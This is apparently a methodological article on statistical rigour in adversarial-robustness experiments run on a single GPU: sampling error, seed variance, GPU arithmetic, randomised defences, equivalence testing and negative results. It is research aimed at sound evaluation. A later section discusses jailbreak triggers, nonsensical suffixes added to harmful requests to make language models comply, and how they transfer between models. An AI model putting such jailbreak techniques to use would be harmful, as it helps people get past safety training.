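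A deployed service may filter requests and answers, give the model hidden instructions and limit the number of tries. A test on downloaded weights leaves all of this out. If the attack succeeds, it shows a weakness in the model, but the service's other protections might still block the attack. If it fails, the service may still be open to attacks that need more compute than one GPU can provide.

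## Test-set size, random seeds and hardware differences

The result of a robustness experiment can change when a researcher tests other images, trains the model again or runs the same code on another graphics card. The effect of each change needs its own estimate, and the "±" after a published figure usually covers only one. For example, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) reports a robust accuracy of 10.9 ± 2.4% on CIFAR-10 in its corrected re-test. The 2.4 is the standard deviation over ten runs on the same 100 images, so it measures the randomness of the defence. Testing another 100 images could change the result by more.

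### Sampling error in the test images

Suppose a researcher attacks N randomly chosen images and the model still classifies a share p of them correctly. The 95% margin of error is about

$$\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

At 50% robust accuracy, the 95% margin of error from sampling is ±9.8 percentage points with 100 test images, ±3.1 with 1,000 and ±1 with 10,000. Halving the margin requires four times as many images.

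This formula works badly near 0% and 100%, where the Wilson interval is more reliable. For 11 correct answers out of 100, the Wilson interval runs from about 6% to 19%, which is narrow enough to reject a claim of 62% but too wide to distinguish 8% from 15%.

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, repeatedly resampled the data of three ordinary classification tasks and found that the spread of the results roughly matched the formula. The formula assumes that errors on different images are independent, so a test set with many near-identical pictures needs a wider interval. The images also have to be a random sample. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images for each of 1,000 classes, and many copies are sorted by class, so the first 1,000 files in such a copy cover only 20 classes.

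A confidence interval accounts for uncertainty from the choice of test images, but not for the attack being too weak. In the example above, the upper end of 19% is also an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack could only lower the measured accuracy. The lower end of 6% applies only to accuracy under this attack.

If an attack fails on all 100 test images, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 3%. This limit applies only to the same attack with the same settings on similar images, so it does not limit the share of images that have adversarial examples. If a defence masks its gradients, PGD could fail on 10,000 images, giving an upper limit of 0.03%, yet an attack with a different loss might succeed on nearly all of them.

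### Comparing results on the same images

Many papers claim improvements of about one percentage point. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs roughly

$$N_{\text{separate}}\approx\frac{7.84\times2p(1-p)}{d^2}\qquad\quad N_{\text{same}}\approx\frac{7.84\,q}{d^2}$$

The left formula gives the number of images per model when each model is tested on its own random sample. The right formula applies when both models are tested on the same images, where q is the share of images on which exactly one model survives the attack. The 7.84 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, where 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance and 0.84 to 80% power.

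Detecting a one-point difference in robust accuracy near 55% takes about 39,000 images per model if the models are tested on separate samples, which is nearly four times CIFAR-10's test set. If both models are tested on the same images and disagree on 5% of them, about 3,900 images are enough.

Testing both models on the same images reduces the number of images needed, because those that both models classify correctly under attack, or both misclassify, have no effect on the difference. Suppose that out of 10,000 attacked images, only model A classifies 300 correctly and only model B classifies another 200 correctly. The difference is (300 − 200)/√500, or about 4.5 standard errors, which is very strong evidence that A is more robust to this attack. Treating the two results as separate samples would put the same one-point difference at 1.4 standard errors, which is inconclusive.

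This comparison requires the outcome for every image. Published papers usually give only totals, so a fair comparison with an older model often means attacking it again. Pairing also helps less when the models disagree on more images. If they disagree on 20%, the number of images needed rises to about 15,700, which again exceeds the test set.

Comparing two attacks on one model is easier than comparing two training methods. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack* (2021) describes a learned attack that lowered the robust accuracy of four CIFAR-10 models by only 0.13 to 0.15 points compared with a baseline attack. On one of them, four runs of the learned attack gave 58.57%, 58.59%, 58.58% and 58.57%, and the baseline gave 58.73%. The gap of about 15 images out of 10,000 is small but real, because the model and the images were the same and the learned attack's result hardly changed between runs. The same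 gap between two training methods would mean very little.

### Variation between training runs

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from one training run. Attacking two checkpoints shows which model is more robust, but not which training method is better. The random seed sets the initial weights, the order of the training images and the random crops, so training again with another seed produces a different model.

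In an invented case, method A gives robust accuracies of 50.1%, 50.4% and 50.7% in three runs, and method B gives 50.6%, 50.9% and 51.2%. B leads by 0.5 points on average, and each method has a standard deviation of 0.3. The 95% margin on the difference is

$$2.78\times0.3\times\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3}+\tfrac{1}{3}}\approx0.7$$

The true difference could therefore be anywhere from −0.2 to 1.2 points. The multiplier is 2.78 instead of 1.96 because six runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. With one run of each method, a researcher could have found B ahead by 1.1 points or A ahead by 0.1.

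The table shows how the margin shrinks with more runs if the standard deviation stays at 0.3.

| Runs per method | 95% margin on the difference (points) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 0.2 |

The standard deviation is itself uncertain. If one method's three runs give 0.3, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.16 to 1.9.

Measured values for adversarially trained models are often close to the invented one. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports results from five seeds for each of two methods on CIFAR-10. Standard adversarial training scored 40.71% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Adding a penalty for inconsistent predictions on different alterations of the same image raised this to 48.87%, with a standard deviation of 0.14. The gain of about eight points is far larger than the variation between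 seeds.

The choice of checkpoint mattered much more in that study, and a standard deviation across seeds does not measure its effect. In the main results, which use the final weights, the penalty raised AutoAttack accuracy from 40.43% to 48.57%. With weights from the epoch that did best under ten-step PGD, it raised accuracy from 47.63% to 49.05%, so the gain shrank from 8.1 points to 1.4. Most of the benefit came from preventing a decline late in training, which stopping earlier also largely avoids. The study had no separate validation images, so the best-epoch scores may be slightly too high.

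Smaller gaps are harder to interpret. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) tests models against attacks that can change at most 20 pixels, and reports standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.7 points over three seeds. It concludes that seed variation does not outweigh the gains. That holds for the largest gap in the table, 65.5% compared with 61.2%. But two variants of the fast method scored 63.0% and 62.1%, and the margin on that 0.9-point difference is about ±1.5 points. Showing that the variants are equally good would take an equivalence test.

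Some methods vary far more, such as FGSM training with a random start, which can collapse in one run and not in another. A standard deviation summarizes such results poorly, so listing every run is more informative.

Some papers report how much the score varies between runs of the attack, rather than between training runs. *RobustBench* (2020), which introduced the leaderboard, ran AutoAttack with four seeds on each of four trained models and found very small fluctuations, so one AutoAttack run per model is usually enough. This test doesn't measure how much the score would change if someone retrained the model.

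When every model is tested on the same images, the variation across seeds also excludes the error that comes from the choice of test images. For standard adversarial training in the consistency study, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.28 points, while the sampling formula gives a standard error of 0.49 points for 10,000 images at the accuracy measured. The seed figure can be smaller because mostly the same images are hard for every run. A different test set could raise or lower all five results together.

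### Which sources of variation matter most

Bouthillier and colleagues measured these effects in ordinary training, without attacks. They used five tasks: image classification on CIFAR-10, image segmentation, two language tasks and a prediction problem from immunology. For each source of randomness, they trained 200 models while holding the others fixed. The experiments took about eight GPU-years.

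Resampling the data caused the most variance. Changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much. Changing the order of the training data and repeating the search for good settings, such as the learning rate, each caused about as much variance as changing the initial weights. Researchers who change only the initial weights therefore leave out most of the variance.

Running more seeds does not solve this, because the runs still share the same settings and data. If the results of k runs have variance σ² and a correlation of ρ with one another, their average has variance

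$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}+\frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\,\sigma^2$$

The first term shrinks as k grows, but the second approaches ρσ². With ρ at 0.5, an unlimited number of runs is no better than two independent ones. Bouthillier and colleagues found roughly this on their best task when they changed only the initial weights, which is common practice.

The ideal method is to repeat the search for settings in every run, which took 1,070 hours for 100 runs. Searching once and then changing everything else between runs took 21 hours. On some tasks this shorter procedure was nearly as good as 100 complete repeats, but on others it was only about as good as two. It is a sensible choice for one machine because it takes no longer than changing the initial weights alone. A study meant for comparison with RobustBench must keep the standard test set, but it can change the training and validation split.

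Bouthillier and colleagues also simulated how often common ways of comparing methods lead to a wrong conclusion. Comparing a single run of each method produced a false improvement about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of real ones. They recommend estimating the probability that method A beats method B in a random pair of runs. They call an improvement meaningful if this probability is at least 75%, and the number of runs needed to detect that is

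$$N\ge\left(\frac{1.645+1.645}{\sqrt6\,(0.75-0.5)}\right)^2\approx29$$

The value 1.645 corresponds to a 5% error rate for false improvements and the same rate for missed ones. If the standard deviation is 0.3 points, a 75% chance of winning corresponds to a gain of about 0.3 points. At the speeds Wong and colleagues reported, 29 runs of each of two methods would take about six hours with FGSM training and 17 hours with PGD training. With the 116-minute PGD runs in Pan and Yao's benchmark, they would take nearly five days. Few single-machine studies can spend that long on every comparison, but detecting a gain of several points takes far fewer runs.

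Using the same seeds and data splits for both methods can further reduce the number of runs needed, because part of the variation then cancels. Pairing the runs this way may not help when there are very few of them. If the correlation between paired runs is 0.5, pairing widens the margin in the three-run example from 0.68 to 0.75, because the spread must be estimated from only three differences. With ten runs, it narrows the margin from 0.28 to 0.21.

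### How rounding changes an attack

Rounding can make the sign of a gradient depend on the order in which its terms are added. The usual 16-bit format can represent only even numbers between 2,048 and 4,096. Suppose the gradient for one pixel is the sum of 2,048, 1, 1, −2,048 and −1, which is 1. A computer that adds these from left to right rounds 2,048 + 1 back to 2,048 twice and ends at −1. If it adds the two ones first, it gets 1. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so it would move the pixel in opposite directions in the two cases.

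Graphics cards often keep running totals in 32 bits even when the inputs are 16-bit, which makes such cases much rarer. They can still occur when large positive and negative terms nearly cancel.

A graphics card splits a long sum among many threads. In some operations, each thread adds its part to the total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition can change from run to run. The software may also use different routines for different batch sizes, and these may divide the sums differently. The same image can then get slightly different logits in a batch of 64 than in a batch of 128.

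Small numerical differences can send two runs of an attack along different paths, but both are valid searches, so the effect is similar to starting from a slightly different point. The differences matter more in the final check, because a program that stops at the first error may save an image that is barely across the decision boundary. If the wrong class leads by 0.0001, classifying the image again at another precision or batch size could give the right answer. Continuing the attack until the wrong class has a clear lead avoids most such cases. The researcher can also recheck the saved images at 32 bits with two batch sizes, which takes only a few forward passes per image.

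### Measured effects of GPU arithmetic

Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, tested whether the order of additions alone can cause errors. They first used a simple classifier that adds 1,000 products in 64-bit arithmetic and checks which side of a boundary the total falls on. For inputs exactly on the boundary, trying different orders shifted the total by up to about 3 × 10⁻⁹, while a thousand ordinary runs on an Nvidia H100 shifted it by at most 0.9 × 10⁻⁹. Inputs slightly further from the boundary never changed class. The zone where inputs could change class was wider in 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic.

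They then trained 100 copies of a graph neural network that sorts scientific papers by topic using the citations between them. These networks add up information from neighbouring papers, and the standard software does this in no fixed order. They counted an input as wrong if any of 10,000 identical runs misclassified it.

The researchers also tried to cause errors deliberately. In one method, they ran matrix multiplications on the same card, with the matrix size tuned to disturb the order of additions, and counted a success if the prediction changed in at least 75% of runs. In another, they used gradients to search for the most harmful order, whether or not the card would ever produce it. The table gives the average number of correct answers out of 500.

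| Change to the input | Fixed order | 10,000 ordinary runs | Tuned background work | Worst order found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 405 | 405 | 403 | 402 |
| PGD, size 0.001 | 348 | 348 | 348 | 348 |
| PGD, size 0.01 | 326 | 326 | 313 | 309 |
| FGSM, size 0.1 | 340 | 340 | 328 | 321 |
| Random noise, size 0.1 | 402 | 402 | 389 | 383 |
| Attack towards the boundary, size 0.01 | 316 | 316 | 303 | 298 |

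Ordinary variation between runs made no difference to the average, here or in the other 15 settings tested. The tuned background work reduced the number of correct answers by at most 13 (2.6 percentage points), and the worst order found reduced it by at most 19 (3.8 points). The paper gives a maximum drop of 4.6% for the background work, citing the case in the last row, but correct answers there fell from 316 to 303, which does not support that figure. The paper also describes random noise as hardly affected, although the random noise row lost as many correct answers as any other.

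These results are mostly reassuring for someone testing a model at home. The 13 lost answers required an attacker who could run chosen programs on the same card, which the usual threat model does not allow. Sampling error on 500 inputs is about ±4 points, which is larger than any of the drops. The effect was also irregular, with no drop for PGD at 0.001 and one of the largest drops for PGD at 0.01.

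The search for the worst order may miss a worse one, a weakness it shares with any failed attack. Shanmugavelu and colleagues call it a worst-case bound, but also say it does not guarantee finding an error. They expect the results to extend to other types of network, but these experiments covered only graph networks and the simple classifier. Image classifiers may use different operations, and the size of the effect on them is still unknown.

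Hardware probably matters more in training, where a small difference in one update affects all the later ones. Bouthillier and colleagues found that results varied with the GPU model and the version of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, but they did not measure by how much. Their convolutional networks gave repeatable results only after they switched on PyTorch's deterministic mode and turned off its automatic choice of the fastest routine. They never made the segmentation task fully repeatable, even with every seed fixed.

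These settings make runs repeatable on one machine but don't guarantee the same result on another. A researcher who trains with a published seed on a different GPU should treat the result as a new training run and not judge the replication by whether it matches the published score exactly.

### Repeated tests of randomised defences

A defence that adds fresh noise to each input classifies an altered image correctly with some probability p. One evaluation per image gives a noisy estimate of the average p, so researchers usually repeat the test. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, uses the mean and standard deviation of five runs. Zhang and colleagues used ten. They also attacked images that the defence had misclassified before the attack, because it might classify the same images correctly with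 different noise.

Repeating runs does not make up for testing on too few images. Given the standard deviation of 2.4 points between the ten runs, their average has a margin of error of about ±4.2 points, mostly because the test used only 100 images. If each run repeats the whole attack, a single run on 1,000 images would take the same compute and reduce the margin to about ±1.9 points.

Repetition can also turn chance errors into apparently successful attacks. Suppose a defence misclassifies each image on 1% of random draws, whatever the attacker does. An attack with 10 restarts of 100 steps that checks the prediction after every step makes 1,000 checks, so its probability of seeing at least one error is 1 − 0.99^1000, or more than 99.99%. A program that stops at the first error would report a robust accuracy near zero for a defence that answers correctly 99% of the time.

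Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2023) describe this problem for their own defence in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing*. The defence adds noise inside the network and takes a majority vote over 100 draws. It rejects an image if the vote is too divided, so even an unaltered image will eventually be rejected if someone submits it often enough. To remove these chance errors, they used one fixed set of noise vectors whenever they ran several attacks on the same image. The result therefore describes the defence with those particular vectors. Testing a few other sets would show how much the choice matters.

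Choosing the best of several attacks can introduce the same bias. The AutoAttack paper selects, for each image, the attack that did best on average over five runs. If those five runs also supply the final score, lucky runs inflate the attack's success rate. In an extreme case where four attacks each have a 50% chance of success on every image, the best of the four would appear to succeed 72% of the time. Scoring the selected images on new runs removes the bias.

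Whether repeated tries should count depends on the threat model. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who repeatedly submits the same image and needs only one error. A defence that answers correctly 99% of the time has a 37% chance of answering correctly on all 100 tries. Such errors are real failures if a service allows unlimited attempts, but the attacker did not need an adversarial example to cause them. Results are clearer when accuracy on one try and accuracy over N tries are reported separately, alongside the results for unaltered images.

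Lucas and colleagues compared randomised smoothing with a version that reuses the same noise for every prediction. Repeated tries lowered the accuracy of the random version but not of the fixed one. They also argue that randomness usually adds no protection against white-box attacks. The two versions of smoothing were about equally robust to PGD once each prediction used about five noisy copies of the input.

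Their evidence is weaker for DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an image and then removes it with an image-generating model. Its robust accuracy was 88% with fresh noise, 83% when it alternated between two noise patterns, and 67% with one fixed pattern. An attacker who averaged the gradient over the two patterns might have done better, so part of the gap between fresh and fixed noise may come from a weak attack on the random version. A fixed version is still useful for finding faults in an attack because every step is repeatable, but its robust accuracy may differ from that of the defence people would use.

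## Negative results and what a finding of no effect shows

A negative result is a finding that an attack or defence did not work in an experiment, or that a claimed effect did not appear. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that such results should be published. They distinguish new methods that fail to beat existing ones from established methods that do worse than expected. Robustness research needs finer categories, because papers use much the same words for four findings with different possible causes.

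| Finding | Other explanations that limited compute leaves open | Experiment that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| An attack did not work | It stopped too early, followed useless gradients or contained a bug | Run the same code on a control model that it should break, then add steps and try another loss |
| A defence did not help | The attack was too weak to show the gain, or the settings did not suit the defence | Attack both models harder, tune both equally and include the set-up that the defence's developers recommend |
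| A published result did not reproduce | The software, number format or data differed, or the original result was luck | Run the released code with the original settings, then change one thing at a time |
| A difference was too small to detect | The study had too few runs or test images | Choose the smallest difference that matters, work out how many runs can rule it out, and do them all |

### Failed attacks and defences that seem not to help

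In language-model tests, an attack can also fail because the prompt has the wrong format. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) gives an example from Llama 2, an open chat model from Meta. The correct prompt includes a whitespace token that the standard software leaves out, even when the researcher uses the right template. Researchers can rule this out by printing the exact tokens that reach the model, which takes almost no compute.

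A defence can seem useless because the attack is too weak to show its benefit. Mosbach and colleagues trained classifiers on Tiny ImageNet, using attacked images for half or all of the training, with and without adversarial logit pairing. They attacked 1,000 test images with ε = 16/255 and random target classes. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | Clean | 10 steps | 400 steps | 400 steps, 100 restarts |
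|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half attacked images | 46.3 | 25.1 | 13.5 | 9.4 |
| Half attacked images, with pairing | 45.2 | 26.3 | 18.7 | 13.5 |
| All attacked images | 41.2 | 25.5 | 19.5 | 16.3 |
| All attacked images, with pairing | 37.0 | 25.4 | 19.6 | 16.5 |

Under the strongest attack, the model trained only on attacked images scores seven points higher than the one trained with half its images attacked, a gap of more than four standard errors. Under the ten-step attack, all four models score about the same, so a researcher who ran only that attack would conclude that neither pairing nor a larger share of attacked images made any difference. The strongest attack takes up to 40 million passes per model, compared with 10,000 for the ten-step attack.

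The benefit of pairing also depends on the share of training images that are attacked. Pairing added 4.1 points when half were attacked and 0.2 when all were. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, it added 1.7 and 3.2 points when half were attacked, and lost 2.3 and 0.3 when all were. Kannan and colleagues had mainly recommended attacking half the images, so a test with only attacked images would have missed the set-up in which their method seems to help. The evidence is modest because each model was trained only once and some of the differences are within sampling error.

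### Failed reproductions

When a published result does not reproduce, the new installation may be at fault. *Forging Tree-Ring* (Tamim, Toufique and Islam, 2026) describes several such faults in a student project at Northern University Bangladesh. Tree-Ring hides a pattern in computer-generated images so that a detector can later recognise them. Müller and colleagues had published an attack that produces other images that the detector wrongly accepts. Müller's group used eight A40 cards with 48 GB each, while the students used a free notebook service with two Nvidia T4 cards and 14.6 GB of usable memory each.

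To save memory, Tamim and colleagues ran the image generator in 16 bits. The detector then returned invalid numbers because one component needed 32 bits, although the image quality scores looked normal. A program that counted an invalid number as "no watermark" would have reported that the attack failed. In another session, a leftover file made their set-up script skip installing the right library versions.

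After they fixed these problems, the detector accepted all six genuine images, none of the six unmarked ones and five of the six forgeries. This confirms that the attack works, but the true success rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. All 18 images also shared one watermark key. Each attack took about five and a half minutes, so even this hardware could have run 100 attacks in roughly nine hours.

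The project produced a small negative result. After reading the detector's code, Tamim and colleagues expected its strongest detections to reach the limits of the computer's number format, but their measurements contradicted this. They also couldn't test a second image generator, because the T4 doesn't support the number format the generator needs. They correctly report this as a hardware limit rather than a negative result, because they never ran the experiment.

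Tamim and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which Hwang and colleagues reproduced only part of Tree-Ring's published results. Hwang and colleagues closely matched the published performance on unaltered images, but on rotated images they measured an AUC of 0.463, whereas the original paper reported 0.935. (AUC is the chance that the detector scores a random watermarked image higher than a random unmarked one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) They concluded that the gap arose because rotating an image's pixels does not rotate the hidden pattern in the same way. The gap remained when they changed the model version and other settings. A broken installation is unlikely to explain it, because the unaltered images gave the expected result.

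Many reproductions never reach a result. Tamim and colleagues cite a survey of about 750 papers on machine-learning security, in which 60% came without code and 56% of the available code and data packages did not run. Other single-machine results are also hard to find, because many papers do not state their hardware. *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity* (2025), a review of defences that use generative networks, found this information in only 130 of 231 studies.

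### How to show that a difference is negligible

Researchers often write "no difference" when a significance test finds nothing. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, call this one of the most widespread misinterpretations in science. The methods may be equivalent, or the study may have been too small or too noisy to detect a difference. In the table above, pairing changed accuracy from 16.3% to 16.5% when all the training images were attacked. Treating the two results as separate samples of 1,000 images gives a 90% interval of −2.5 to 2.9 points for the difference. This is compatible with no effect, but also with a gain large enough that many researchers would highlight it.

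An equivalence test can support a claim of no meaningful difference. The researcher first chooses a margin δ, the smallest difference that would matter. The usual procedure, which Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains for non-specialists, then runs two one-sided tests. One asks whether the data rule out a difference of δ or more in favour of method A, and the other asks the same for method B. With a 5% error rate for each, both tests succeed exactly when the 90% interval lies between −δ and δ:

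$$-\delta<\hat d-t\cdot\mathrm{SE}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat d+t\cdot\mathrm{SE}<\delta$$

Here d̂ is the measured difference, SE its standard error and t a multiplier that depends on the number of runs.

Suppose a researcher trains each of two methods ten times and sets δ at 0.5 points. The average robust accuracies are 50.4% and 50.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points between runs for each method. The standard error is 0.13 and t is 1.73, so the interval for the difference runs from −0.03 to 0.43 points. The whole interval lies within the margin, so the researcher can call the methods equivalent for this purpose. With the same averages and standard deviations from three runs each, the interval would run from −0.32 to 0.72, and the test would be inconclusive.

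Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, analyse a real but inconclusive comparison. Knopov had trained a classifier in two ways and measured how well each version could tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones. With only two runs of each, the equivalence test gave a p-value of 0.33, above the 0.05 threshold, even though the average AUCs were within 0.006 of each other and the equivalence margin was 0.01. That p-value implies a 90% interval extending at least 0.02 either side of the estimate.

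The experiment had almost no chance of showing equivalence. With two runs per method, the critical t value is at least 2.92 and the standard error equals the typical standard deviation between runs. Even with identical averages, showing equivalence would have required that standard deviation to be below 0.0034, about half the value that the p-value implies. Using simulations, Knopov and Shvai estimate that the chance of success was about 3%. They calculate that 12 runs per method would have given an 80% chance if the methods were equal.

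A standard approximation gives the number of runs needed for that 80% chance:

$$n\approx17.1\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

where σ is the standard deviation between runs. If σ is 0.3 points, a margin of 0.5 takes about 7 runs per method, 0.3 takes about 18 and 0.1 takes about 155. At the PGD training speed that Wong and colleagues reported on an RTX 2080 Ti, 18 runs of each method take about 10 hours and 155 take nearly four days. The formula assumes no true difference, so methods that differ slightly need more.

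Researchers usually estimate σ from a few pilot runs, and the estimate can easily be too low. Knopov and Shvai found that using an upper confidence limit for the pilot variance makes it much less likely that the main study will be too small. They also point out that extra runs on a shared test set can show equivalence only on that set, so two methods might still differ on other images.

An equivalence test can also mislead when the attack is weak. In Mosbach and colleagues' results, models trained with half of their images attacked and models trained with all of them attacked had accuracies within half a point of each other under ten-step PGD. With enough test images, a researcher could have shown that the models were equivalent under that attack, but their accuracies differed by seven points under the strongest attack.

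### Choosing the margin

A finding of equivalence can depend on the margin. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares language-model designs by their loss, and five of ten pairs were equivalent at a margin of 0.02 and all ten at 0.03. The study also included a control design whose loss was 0.033 lower than the best of the others. The test detected this difference, so it was sensitive enough to find a difference of that size. But a margin of 0.03 is almost as large as this difference, which the study treats as real, so the result at 0.02 is more convincing.

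Researchers should justify a margin with reasons from outside the data. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a margin of 5 percentage points because the groups of models it compares differ by 30 to 48 points, and it also gives results for margins of 3 and 7. In a robustness study, the justification could be compute. If a defence doubles training time and the researcher would use it only for a gain of at least one point of robust accuracy, one point is a sensible margin.

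A failed replication can take its margin from the original study. *Effects of tDCS on the attentional blink revisited*, a psychology paper on brain stimulation, uses the effect that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. If the replication rules out an effect that large, the original study was probably too small to detect the real one, if there is one. Suppose a paper compared two models with about 50% robust accuracy on separate samples of 1,000 images. The standard error of the difference is 2.2 points, and the effect with a 33% chance of detection is

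$$(1.96-0.44)\times2.2\approx3.4\ \text{points}$$

If a replication measured a one-point gain on 10,000 images per model, the upper limit on the gain would be about 2.2 points. The original evidence would then look weak, but a small gain would still be possible.

Some studies set the equivalence margin after seeing the data, choosing the narrowest one that contains the interval. Such a margin always exists, so finding one does not show equivalence. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls these figures exclusion bounds, which only rule out effects at least that large. One of its replications had a bound of ±0.427, which the paper describes as "inconclusive rather than null". A researcher who forgot to set a margin beforehand can still report an exclusion bound.

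### Early stopping and robust overfitting

In a well-known negative result, *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) showed that ordinary PGD adversarial training, stopped early, matched the gains of almost all the newer methods. During PGD training, robust accuracy on test images peaked soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then declined, while accuracy on the attacked training images kept rising. The paper called this robust overfitting.

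| Dataset and ε | Best epoch | End of training | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 | 22.8 |

Robust overfitting is a slower and less complete decline than the catastrophic overfitting of FGSM training.

TRADES reported 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 using an early checkpoint, which made it seem much better than fully trained PGD models, at 48.6%. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. Ordinary PGD training, stopped at its best epoch and tested with the same attack as TRADES, scored 57.7%. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping could match the gains of almost all recent methods.

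Choosing the best epoch on the test set can inflate the score. One study that had done this checked the effect by holding out 1,000 training images and using them to decide when to stop. A ResNet-18 trained this way reached 53.1%, compared with 53.3% when the epoch was chosen on the test set, so the inflation was small.

Rice and colleagues also tried other remedies for overfitting, mostly on a single RTX 2080 Ti. Models trained with two kinds of penalty on large weights, with cutout (which hides part of each image) or with mixup (which blends pairs of images) scored 44.8% to 51.2% at the end of training, all below early stopping. At its best epoch, mixup reached 53.7%, which is 0.4 points above early stopping but too small a difference to interpret from one run. Adding 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier raised the best score to 59.8%.

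Later work supports the main finding, but PGD training does not fully match TRADES. TRADES kept a small lead when Pang and colleagues gave both methods the same weight decay, which Rice and colleagues had not done. Most of the apparent eight-point gain therefore came from stopping early, but a small part was real. More recent records have come largely from bigger models and more training images, which fits with the one remedy that clearly worked in 2020.

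*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still lists robust overfitting as a central failure of adversarial training, and says that early stopping and weight averaging only partly relieve it. Researchers have linked it to noisy labels and memorising hard examples, among other causes. According to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, it is much weaker on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation bound of 2/255 than at larger bounds. A single-machine study that uses a small ε, or stops after a few epochs to save time, could therefore find no robust overfitting even though its training method does not prevent it.

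### Triggers that did not transfer

Another negative result concerns the transfer of attacks between language models. In 2023, Zou and colleagues used a gradient search to find adversarial triggers, nonsensical strings added to a harmful request. They reported that triggers found on a few small open models also worked on other models, including commercial ones.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, tested this claim on 13 open models. They used three of the original study's groups of source models and found three triggers for each group, with up to 24 hours for each search. They then measured how much each trigger raised the rate of harmful answers compared with the plain request. Some triggers worked on models outside their source group, but the average increase was close to zero on all six models trained with preference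 optimisation, a method in which models learn from comparisons between better and worse answers.

Meade and colleagues also repeated part of the earlier experiment with its original settings and obtained similar results on four open models. Three of those models had been used to find the triggers, so only the fourth tests transfer to a new model. The team also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5-Turbo. They attribute their different conclusion to the wider range of models they tested. This is plausible, because Zou and colleagues reported no transfer results for Llama 2, one of the models that resisted the triggers.

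Nine triggers are a small sample, though. If all nine fail on a model, up to 28% of such searches could still produce a trigger that works on it (at 95% confidence). Meade and colleagues also searched for triggers directly on the preference-optimised models, but many of those triggers failed even on the models they came from. Their failure on other models is therefore little evidence about transfer. The team argues that a 24-hour search takes more compute than an average attacker has, but this doesn't show what a longer search would find.

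The 2024 preprint was titled *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. The published version is more careful, saying that triggers are "not consistently transferable" and that working ones may exist. This fits the evidence better, since one model that resists a trigger disproves universality, but no number of failed searches can rule out a transferable trigger.

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) later generated 10,000 triggers for each of four models. They found that transfer does occur and depends on the model, the request and the trigger. Together, the two studies suggest that a test with a few triggers can easily overstate or understate transfer.

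### Whether to publish negative results

Karl and colleagues argue that when failures go unpublished, other researchers waste time and compute on ideas that someone has already tried. Publishing a failure also lets others find out why the idea failed or improve on it. Karl and colleagues count the discovery of adversarial examples, which started a field of research, as a negative result about existing classifiers.

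The main objection to publishing a negative result is that the failure may come from poor tuning, an unsuitable test problem or faulty code, and could put others off a sound idea. Small studies are especially open to this objection. Bouthillier and colleagues estimated that single-run comparisons miss 75% of real improvements and have a 10% false-positive rate. Suppose half of all new ideas are sound. At those error rates, a failed comparison lowers the chance that an idea is sound only from 50% to 45%. If the study detected 80% of real improvements with a 5% false-positive rate, a failure would lower the chance to 17%.

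Karl and colleagues reply that positive results have the same weaknesses, since a method may do better only because of lucky settings or a favourable dataset. They argue that reviewers should judge the quality of the experiment in both cases. This is fair for training comparisons but less so for attacks, because a failed attack is much harder to check than a successful one. Other researchers are also more likely to rerun a promising method than a failed one, so an error in a negative result may go uncorrected for longer.

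A researcher who keeps an inconclusive result private usually drops the idea anyway, and nobody else learns what the test was. If the numbers are public, others can combine them. Four independent studies that each measure the same gain to within two points can together measure it to within one, even if each was inconclusive alone. An inconclusive study is therefore worth publishing as long as it reports the uncertainty interval and does not claim that the method failed.

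Karl and colleagues suggest that reviewers assess the idea and the experimental design before seeing the results. This would suit single-machine studies, because a reviewer could point out that two runs per method are too few before the researcher spends a week running them.

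## How to report a single-machine study

Readers can judge a small study only if its report states how hard the researcher searched, on which inputs and with how many runs. Together, existing checklists cover most of this, but each omits something that matters for robustness research on one machine.

### What the checklists cover

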